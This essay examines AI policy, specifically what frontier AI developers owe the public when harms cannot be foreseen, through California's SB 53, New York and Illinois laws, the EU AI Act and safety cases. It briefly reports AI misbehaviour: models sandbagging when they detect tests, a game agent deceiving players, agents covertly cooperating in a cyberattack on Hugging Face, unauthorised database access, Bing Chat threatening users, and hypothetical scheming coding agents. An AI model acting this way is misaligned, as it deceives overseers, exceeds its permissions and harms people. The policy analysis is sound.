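# Safety duties of AI developers when harms cannot be foreseen

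## What makes a harm unforeseen, and why that matters for rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which now also write software, search the web and work as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little human supervision. Lawmakers have had to decide what the developers of these models owe the public. Nobody, including the developers, can list in advance all the harms that a new model might cause. A statute that forbids particular harms will therefore miss some, and people who agree on this still disagree about what should replace it.

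*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. "Most capable" is a poor phrase for a statute, so legislators usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. The bill analysis *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) records a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This measure is crude and is becoming more so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a training threshold does not count.

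Engineers specify what ordinary software should do, but developers train a frontier model without anyone writing down what it can do. They take a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it an enormous body of text, images and code, while an algorithm corrects the weights each time the network makes a bad prediction. After weeks or months of this, they train it further by rewarding answers they like and penalising those they don't. The training target, such as predicting the next word, matches only part of what the developers want, and researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output. Developers therefore have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

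Tests find what the testers thought to look for. In 2024, the legal scholar Noam Kolt described the worry that models have a "capabilities overhang", meaning abilities that nobody has measured. In one of his examples, a model went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering nearly all of them correctly after only a longer training run. In another, an agent built to play the strategy game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. Testing has become harder since then. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have scored below their true ability, so testers can get misleading results even for abilities they thought to test.

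### Three gaps in what a developer knows

A harm is unforeseen when the developer had not identified its kind, its cause or its likelihood before it happened. A single incident can involve more than one of these gaps, but each causes a different problem for a rule.

The deepest gap arises when a model causes a kind of harm that nobody has listed. No current example can be given, because describing one would put it on the list. There are past examples, and the Diplomacy agent is a mild one. Its builders set out to win a board game and got a system that manipulated people. Kolt calls it notoriously difficult to protect against unknown risks from unknown capabilities, and this seems, if anything, to understate the difficulty.

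More often, a familiar kind of harm arises by an unfamiliar route. Bad medical advice is a well-known risk of chatbots. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer could have listed unsafe medical advice as its top concern, passed the usual tests, and still released a model that was more likely to give such advice because of a change meant to make it nicer. Cyberattacks are also a familiar harm, but one in July 2026 came by an unusual route. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's own agents attacked the model-sharing platform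 Hugging Face from a supposedly secure internal environment.

Sometimes a developer knows the kind of harm and the route to it, but not how likely the harm is. In 2025, several companies tested whether new models could help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. The route is simple, since the novice asks and the model explains. The tests did not settle whether this help would make a real difference, and because the companies could not rule it out, they released the models with additional safeguards. Part of the uncertainty lies outside the model, since Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to judge how far material barriers still stop people who want such weapons.

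### Rules about outcomes and rules about conduct

The obvious way to write a safety rule is to forbid a specific result, such as a model helping to make a nerve agent or bringing down a power grid. The public can understand an outcome rule like this, and engineers are free to choose how to prevent the result.

A rule that names specific harms cannot cover a kind of harm that nobody had thought of when it was drafted. Drafters can use broader wording instead. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Such wording covers more harms, but it requires the developer to judge how risky a model is, which the developer cannot do for a danger it has not imagined.

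A rule against a harm still applies when nobody knows how the harm will come about, and a company that causes the harm has broken the rule, but the rule doesn't help the company beforehand. The maker of a warm chatbot presumably already wanted to avoid unsafe medical advice, but it had no reason to check again after changing the tone. The company is penalized only after the patient has followed the advice. The argument for liability rests mostly on the hope that a large enough penalty might push developers to look for such harms on their own.

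When only the likelihood of a harm is unknown, the difficulty is deciding whether a model can be released. If the rule forbids only the attack itself, the regulator has to wait for an attack. If it forbids releasing a model that might help with an attack, somebody has to decide whether a developer who says "we could not rule it out" has broken the rule. If so, the rule would have blocked several of the new models of 2025. Otherwise, it has no effect at release, the only point at which it could have prevented an attack.

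The alternative is to regulate what the developer does. A conduct duty requires the developer to look for ways its model could do damage, test for them, record and disclose the results, and respond, perhaps by adding a safeguard or holding back the release. A developer can do all of this without knowing what it will find, and an inspector can check that it has done so before anyone gets hurt.

Some conduct duties are transparency duties, which require the developer to tell the public or a government about its safety plans, test results or incidents. Others are proactive safety duties, which require the developer to search for risks and reduce them before harm occurs. Proposals in California have applied both kinds of duty to the ability to switch a model off. SB 1047 would have required developers to have this ability. In 2025, when the legislature considered SB 53, the bill that became California's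 frontier AI law, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed only that developers disclose whether they had it.

A conduct duty can apply to a harm of unknown kind, which an outcome rule cannot, but it may not catch that harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of environmental and safety regulation, reports that formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments have rarely informed decisions as their designers hoped. Many turned to easier questions or became mere procedure. A frontier developer could likewise run the tests it knows how to run and file the results, yet learn nothing about a harm that nobody had listed.

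### Two dilemmas about timing

When to regulate is as contested as what to require. Models improve from month to month, but major laws take years and evidence about harm emerges slowly. Legislatures therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that are useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, so a bill drafted at the start of that period would have been based on models that were much weaker at mathematics.

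Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 shows the conflict between acting before harm occurs and basing rules on evidence. He wrote that California should not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public, but he also refused to settle for a solution without an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Waiting for better evidence may be riskier than it seems. In complex systems where failures cascade, an intervention can fail because it comes too late, even if it is better informed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) extends this possibility to AI. Whether AI harms will spread this way is a conjecture, but if they do, the evidence will arrive when little can be done about them.

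But some early rules produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "evidence-generating policy" for this reason, and one of their examples is a system for reporting adverse events, which helps people learn what models do after release. Such a rule creates some needless paperwork if the risks prove small, but lets lawmakers find out sooner if they prove large. The dilemma is much more serious for a rule that requires a particular safeguard, because someone must already have understood the danger to write it. This is a reason to consider the objection "too early" separately for each duty, and to be suspicious of it as an objection to having any duties at all.

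David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related dilemma in 1980. In the early stages of a technology, people could still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Unlike the evidence dilemma, which is about whether a rule will be right, Collingridge's is about whether anyone can still change the technology once they know what to change. This is difficult largely because other people have by then built businesses and habits around it.

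AI is already partly entrenched. The United Nations panel estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Applications in health care, finance and education rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to all the products that depend on it, and repairing it disrupts them. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model after that.

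Collingridge's answer, as Genus and Stirling set it out, was to rely less on prediction and to prefer choices that people can correct, by keeping several technical options open, favouring technologies that tolerate error, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. For frontier models, this approach seems to favour duties that keep a model correctable after release, such as monitoring it and being able to withdraw it, over duties to forecast its effects. The advice to avoid dependence on a few large units is hard to reconcile with an industry built on a handful of very large models.

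The historical record is better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists among the successes some new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, for instance through pollutants whose behaviour scientists already understood. It also includes nuclear power and civil aviation, where the paths to an accident were complex and hard to calculate, but technically competent organisations ran the systems and engineers built in layers of backup. The article puts diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases, which fairly describes a general-purpose model. Frontier AI does share one advantage with nuclear power, in that a regulator can put pressure on a small number of operators, but this lasts only while those operators keep control of the models.

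### Who knows, and who is bound

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, although both dilemmas are stated as if everyone were equally ignorant. A developer knows what data went into its model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Much of that stays private, sometimes for decent reasons such as security or trade secrets. The developer may also be running a more capable model internally than any outsider has seen. Independent researchers cannot reproduce the evidence because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The United Nations panel observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that the companies largely design the tests, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

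Some harms will therefore surprise the public without having surprised the developer. These harms are undisclosed rather than unforeseen, and a transparency duty is the natural remedy. Disclosure helps much less with a danger the developer has not found, since even an honest company cannot publish what it does not know. Someone has to look for such dangers, and the developer is best placed to do it because it has the weights, the usage records and the staff who built the model. But it may lack the motive. Kolt argues that AI companies are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the consequences of harms that fall on society at large.

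Developers have nonetheless promised to do much of this work. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In a safety framework, a developer states which risks it tests for, what level of risk prompts it to act, and what it then does. Most of this work is still a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no statute requires, and a company can usually change the terms it wrote. A legal duty binds the developer whether or not it agrees, and a court or an agency can penalise a breach. A statute can also combine the two by requiring a developer to publish a safety plan while letting it decide most of what the plan contains.

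There are five competing positions on what developers should owe the public. The first would require developers to disclose their plans, test results and incidents before the law regulates how they make models safe, which is close to the "trust but verify" approach of Bommasani and colleagues. The second would require developers to search for dangers and reduce them before any harm occurs. Kolt leans this way in calling for regulators to anticipate large-scale harm. The third would rely mainly on developers' voluntary commitments while the science is young, because its supporters expect these to adapt faster than statutes. The fourth would leave safety decisions to developers and make them pay for the damage that follows. The fifth would give model developers no special duties, because existing law can deal with the people and businesses that use a model to do harm.

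## The case for requiring disclosure first

Supporters of requiring disclosure first argue that a legislature is mostly guessing when it prescribes safeguards against harms it cannot list. They think it should first require developers to produce evidence about their models and show it to outsiders. It would add stricter rules later, once the evidence showed what to require.

The California report, the fullest statement of this position, resulted from Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. That month he asked three scholars to help the state find a workable approach, and they and their co-writers (Bommasani et al.) delivered the report in June 2025. They took no side on any particular bill and based much of their argument on history.

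Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the danger. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Outsiders obtained much of the tobacco evidence only through decades of lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Earlier disclosure could have spared many smokers from harm, and perhaps the companies from such large payments.

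Both industries had already found the danger they were hiding, so the comparison works best for AI harms that a developer knows about. The internet, another of the report's cases, supports the argument less well. Researchers were publishing warnings about weak computer security by 1976, yet in 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, infected 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers had the information but kept responding to one incident at a time until the flaws were too deeply built in to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act while designs are still new. That is good advice, but it supports early safety work at least as much as early disclosure.

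Developers can report more reliably on their current models and practices than on harms they cannot yet foresee. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for efforts to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models in use. Much of the missing information already exists inside the companies, so publishing it would cost them little. A law requiring its disclosure also stands a better chance in American courts, which are more willing to let the state compel a statement if it is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

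Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to decide how to manage risk, because they understand the technology best, but makes sure others can check their claims. Checking matters because tobacco companies misled people even after good evidence was public. Outside researchers could do some of the checking, but many developers' terms of use forbid the necessary tests. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such testing. Employees could also check some claims if they could speak without losing their jobs.

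Other supporters give different reasons for requiring disclosure first. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, think governments will need years to build institutions able to govern very powerful AI. They put reporting duties among the first steps because these increase government capacity without hindering innovation much.

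A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Trust but Verify* (2026). By then, risks that had been hypothetical were documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had got into outside databases without permission. The Carnegie group still leaves room for gathering evidence first. It describes SB 53 as a first step that should not be the last, and wants California to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

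### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented the law as a blueprint for laws that generate evidence.

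The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

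*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) explains that any such line involves a trade-off, because a broad one burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The revenue test spares small companies, but it measures sales rather than capability. A new laboratory with billions from investors, no rich affiliate and nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties however capable its model was.

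Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

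- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and harm that a model causes in combination with other software when the model's contribution was not material. It also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion matches the California report's advice to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger beyond that of older technologies such as search engines.

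The law therefore centres on a list, even though nobody can list the technology's harms. That list would not cover the chatbots that became less reliable when developers made them warmer. Bad medical advice given to thousands of people one at a time involves no single incident and none of the three kinds of conduct.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight. The statute sets no minimum for any of them. For instance, it does not specify how much outside assessment is enough.

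The company must then follow its own framework. The state can seek a penalty if it does not, which makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law. The company may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must give the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the languages and kinds of output it supports, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a system card, which many already publish with each model. They may redact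 trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This provision is the most relevant to the tobacco precedent, because the tobacco companies could have met a simple duty to publish by publishing misleading statements.

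Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence such an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting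 channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

These rules solve a problem that Bommasani and colleagues identified. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so a safety employee who reports that the company has ignored it is now reporting a violation. An engineer outside the safety team who notices the same thing doesn't get SB 53's special protection and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

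California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives outside researchers no legal protection for testing models, and it requires no audits. An earlier draft required yearly third-party audits, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed. They would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final text omits them.

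### New York and Illinois

New York started with a much stricter bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to an article in Lawfare, it would also have required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to implement "appropriate" safeguards against an unreasonable risk of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The act became law in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 modeled it on California's law, without the ban on risky releases.

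The main remaining difference between New York and California is institutional. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that New York pairs its reporting rules with an oversight office, while California gave the new tasks to existing bodies.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also stays close to California's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm lists stronger internal whistleblower channels among the Illinois additions, though California already requires large developers to run an anonymous channel. The important addition is a requirement for independent audits of frontier developers, the first in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty a year later (Latham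 & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

New York had passed an audit rule too. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the rule disappeared during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, the rule survived a hard fight, partly over who would count as an auditor. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from doing the job, WTTW News reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added rules on who may audit and what an audit must include.

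### Developers write their own standard

The Illinois auditor will check whether a company has complied with its own framework. A clean audit will therefore show that the company followed the framework, but not whether the framework was any good. All three state laws have this problem, because each makes the developer's promises binding but lets the developer choose most of what it promises.

This also gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments. The state can penalise a company for breaking a commitment to run a precise test at a precise threshold, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Cautious lawyers may therefore advise companies to write less. If a commitment becomes inconvenient, the company can amend it and publish its reasons.

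In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, perhaps taking minimum safety measures from the best of the industry's own commitments.

Supporters of disclosure first can accept most of this but disagree about when prescriptive rules should come. Bommasani and colleagues admire building codes, which are highly prescriptive. California, for example, limits each step of a household staircase to 7.5 inches high. But they add that getting such codes right took much trial and error, and nobody yet knows the equivalent number for a frontier model. Until somebody does, they expect a "race to the top", in which published frameworks let customers, journalists and rival companies compare developers, and weak frameworks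 look bad beside strong ones.

This reply is reasonable for the first few years but gets weaker with time. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The act gives nobody the task of considering whether the framework's ten topics should become requirements.

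### Disclosure without prevention

A developer can comply with the release-report rule by publishing an alarming report when it releases the model. SB 53 does not let officials stop the release. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back a model that fails certain tests, it must keep that promise, but the statute does not require it to make one.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the federal government should vet frontier models and decide whether they are safe to release. He points out that the United States has long checked products with a broad effect on health and safety before they reach the public. Such proposals move the duty from disclosure to prevention, and their supporters would consider disclosure inadequate if a catastrophe still occurred.

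Defenders of disclosure answer that publication changes developers' behaviour through the way other people respond. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, under which a company must disclose its condition and investors judge it for themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* similarly proposes that companies publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Scientists and the public could then find flaws in them, and no regulator would need to approve them.

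The securities comparison fails in an important way, because an investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to invest, but the people who would die in an AI-assisted biological attack have no such choice. Bommasani and colleagues observe that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society, and they treat transparency as a means to accountability that often needs other measures too. They also take seriously the criticism that disclosure can become "transparency washing", where companies publish a lot and change little, and respond that governments need a plan for using what companies disclose.

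That answer concedes the objection for the short run. Disclosure can prevent harm if someone who reads it has the power and the will to act, and for the most dangerous models this will usually have to be a government. Supporters would add that a government that can block releases also needs to know which ones to block, and today it would depend on the developers' own tests. The disagreement is over how bad the next few years could be. Someone who thinks one of the next few generations of models might cause a catastrophe would see little value in a policy whose benefits arrive in the following decade.

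### Evidence as a reason to wait

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that industries have often tried to delay regulation by asking for more evidence. They present three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart and ask readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 argument against climate policy, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill.

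Even waiting in good faith has a drawback, because the evidence that emerges on its own is lopsided. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Evidence also tends to look reassuring until something fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

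Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. Ignorance of possible harms can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. But it is the reason to require developers to register models, assess risks or document their security.

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures of this kind. SB 53 later included several of them, such as published plans to reduce risk and protection for whistleblowers, but not others, such as a register of models and regular reports on how people use a model after release. Another proposal would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers. Casper and colleagues argue that without a legal requirement, companies have a reason to avoid writing about dangers, because lawyers warn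 them that an engineer's worried email may end up in front of a jury. They also expect developers to object that documentation will lead to stricter rules. They reply that it may, but only if the contents of the documents persuade people that stricter rules are needed.

So the paper is mostly an argument for disclosure first. It argues against demanding proof before any regulation at all, and the California report makes no such demand. Casper and colleagues also criticise an earlier article, with the same lead writer as the California report, that asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments commit to strong policies. They complain that five of its seventeen signatories had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The Carnegie report of 2026 is more open about such ties, noting for example that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report,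 has since moved to Anthropic. Ties like these are a good reason not to let people close to the industry decide when there is enough evidence, although they do not make an argument wrong.

The objection applies to disclosure first if the stricter rules never come. SB 53 contains no date or finding that would trigger them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice had passed. This gives some grounds for suspicion, because legislators may have chosen disclosure either because they believed in gathering evidence first or because it was all they could get past the lobbyists.

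The Illinois audit rule is some evidence that states are still tightening their rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that California lawmakers introduced further bills in December 2026, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers. The theory predicts stricter bills at about this stage, but lawmakers introduced these without waiting for the evidence that SB 53 was meant to supply. The state's first annual summaries of reports from developers and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, whereas the Hugging Face attack had been in the news since the summer.

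## The case for requiring safety work before harm occurs

While a government gathers evidence from disclosures, developers keep releasing models and people keep using them. Supporters of proactive safety duties think a company that creates a risk nobody understands should have to investigate it, and show that its model is acceptably safe, before exposing anyone else to the risk.

The argument draws heavily on *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the 2024 article in which Kolt described the worry about unmeasured abilities. The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt expects AI to cause such events and doubts that the market will make developers prepare for them.

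He illustrates the market's failure with AI coding tools. If such a tool introduces a security flaw into an app, the app's users suffer most, although they never used the tool. They will struggle to hold the tool's developer responsible, because the programmer should have checked the code. Each user may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, while their combined losses may exceed what any company or insurer could pay. The tool's developer therefore bears only a fraction of the cost, as a polluter does.

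Acting early often costs less than repairing harm, and it leaves lawmakers free to choose differently later. But Kolt's best reason for acting early is that money cannot make up for some harms. He imagines attackers exploiting a flaw in AI systems that control aviation infrastructure, causing an attack on the scale of 9/11 and then a war, harms for which no court could compensate.

Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm and to use a mix of measures that are unlikely to fail together. The measures should keep working as AI spreads, and regulators should keep testing new ones. In one of his examples, an agency pays members of the public to find flaws in AI systems. It randomly assigns participants different rewards, then plants flaws to test whether they find them. Few agencies work this way, perhaps because the results might show that their own programs don't work.

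Kolt does not demand proof of safety before every release. He rejects a strict precautionary principle because forgoing a technology also has drawbacks. People who do demand proof argue that when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the developer should bear the consequences of that ignorance. The developer chose to build the model, profits from it, and can study it or hold it back, while most of the people at risk can do none of this. This is a persuasive reason to make the developer search for dangers, but a weaker reason to require proof of safety, which may not yet be possible for anyone to provide.

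### Europe's open duty to look

The European Union already requires this search by law. Kolt criticised drafts of its AI Act that would have let a developer escape the stricter rules by telling users in the manual to avoid high-risk uses. The version the EU adopted in 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

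Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office can enforce these duties with fines.

The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting these general duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show that they comply in some other adequate way. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety,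 public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, which is unusually good at purchasing and planning. After working through the four listed risks, the company's staff consider how else Heron could do large-scale damage. A hospital group wants to use it to order medicines. Someone on the team wonders what would happen if a thousand hospitals used copies of Heron and every copy read the same rumour of a drug shortage. The copies might all order extra stock on the same morning and cause the rumoured shortage. The company records this as a risk to public health and describes the scenario in detail.

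To analyse the risk, the company studies past shortages, interviews pharmacists and simulates a thousand hospitals. In the simulation, most copies triple their orders within an hour, and the wholesalers run out in two days. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, so other testers explore Heron's behaviour without a particular result in mind. The company uses all these findings to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can give these estimates in words if it has no defensible numbers.

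Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, it should define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. For biological weapons, a developer will normally have set these tiers long before. Nobody had thought of hospital orders until now, so Heron's developer has to set the limit when the model is nearly ready for release and there is pressure to be lenient. Even so, it decides that copies of a model must not be able to exhaust a week's national supply of an essential medicine, and Heron fails that test.

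The company then adds a safeguard that prevents Heron from ordering more than 20% above a hospital's usual amount without a pharmacist's approval. The company repeats the simulation, finds no shortage, and goes through the assessment again before release. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why it accepts the remaining risk and what would invalidate that reasoning. The Code usually also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, but a company can proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

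This worked because somebody thought of the rumour. If nobody had, Heron could have passed with a clean record. An open duty improves the odds because a manager cannot dismiss a worried employee by pointing out that hospitals aren't on the list, but it still depends on there being a worried employee.

### How a safety case works

The developer also has to convince other people that its work is good enough. In some dangerous industries, companies do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

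Heron's safety case might begin with the claim that the model will not cause a national shortage of an essential medicine when hospitals use it for purchasing. The argument is that wholesalers would have enough stock even if every copy of the model placed its largest permitted order on the same day. The evidence is ten thousand simulated trials and a team's failure to get round the order limit in two weeks of trying. The case assumes that wholesalers hold at least two weeks' stock and that hospitals leave the limit in place.

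The evidence would be hard to interpret without the argument. Ten thousand simulations in which nothing goes wrong mean little until somebody explains why the simulated hospitals resemble real ones. Written assumptions are also useful after release. If wholesalers cut their stock to five days, the company can see which part of the case no longer holds and reassess it.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of its method. In one example they criticise, researchers present evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but never explain how the evidence supports the claim. A more serious complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on release and treat a model as safe because testers have found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but they rely mainly on careful decisions throughout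 design. A safety case should start early in development and continue until the system is retired. A company that writes one at the end may produce only "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision the company has already made.

The criticism is fair, but AI developers will find it hard to act on fully. They can document some design decisions, such as removing certain biological research from the training data, but they cannot predict everything a model will be able to do from how it was trained. Safety arguments therefore have to rely more on tests in AI than in aviation, even though some models can tell when they are being tested.

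A safety case can also look good when nobody understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that companies work in a hurry and increasingly use AI to write their safety documents. They propose that whoever approves a system should also have to show that they understand the case themselves, for instance by predicting what the system will do and challenging the argument that it is safe. The approver would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

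The group tried this method by playing the part of an invented company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work beside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write the robots' code, but the agent might scheme, meaning that it might secretly pursue its own goals. RobotCorp's safety case included one that Google DeepMind had already published. The group was able to apply the method, and searching for gaps led them to change the planned system as well as the argument. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone. No real company took part, so the exercise also does not show whether anyone would apply the method carefully a week before a launch.

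The paper's most useful finding for regulators is that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model they buy, but frontier developers do not currently provide one. A real company in RobotCorp's position would have to argue that its robots were safe while knowing little about the system that wrote their code. A rule requiring developers to share their safety cases with customers would help, and it would take little extra work for developers that had already written them.

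### Hazards missing from the case

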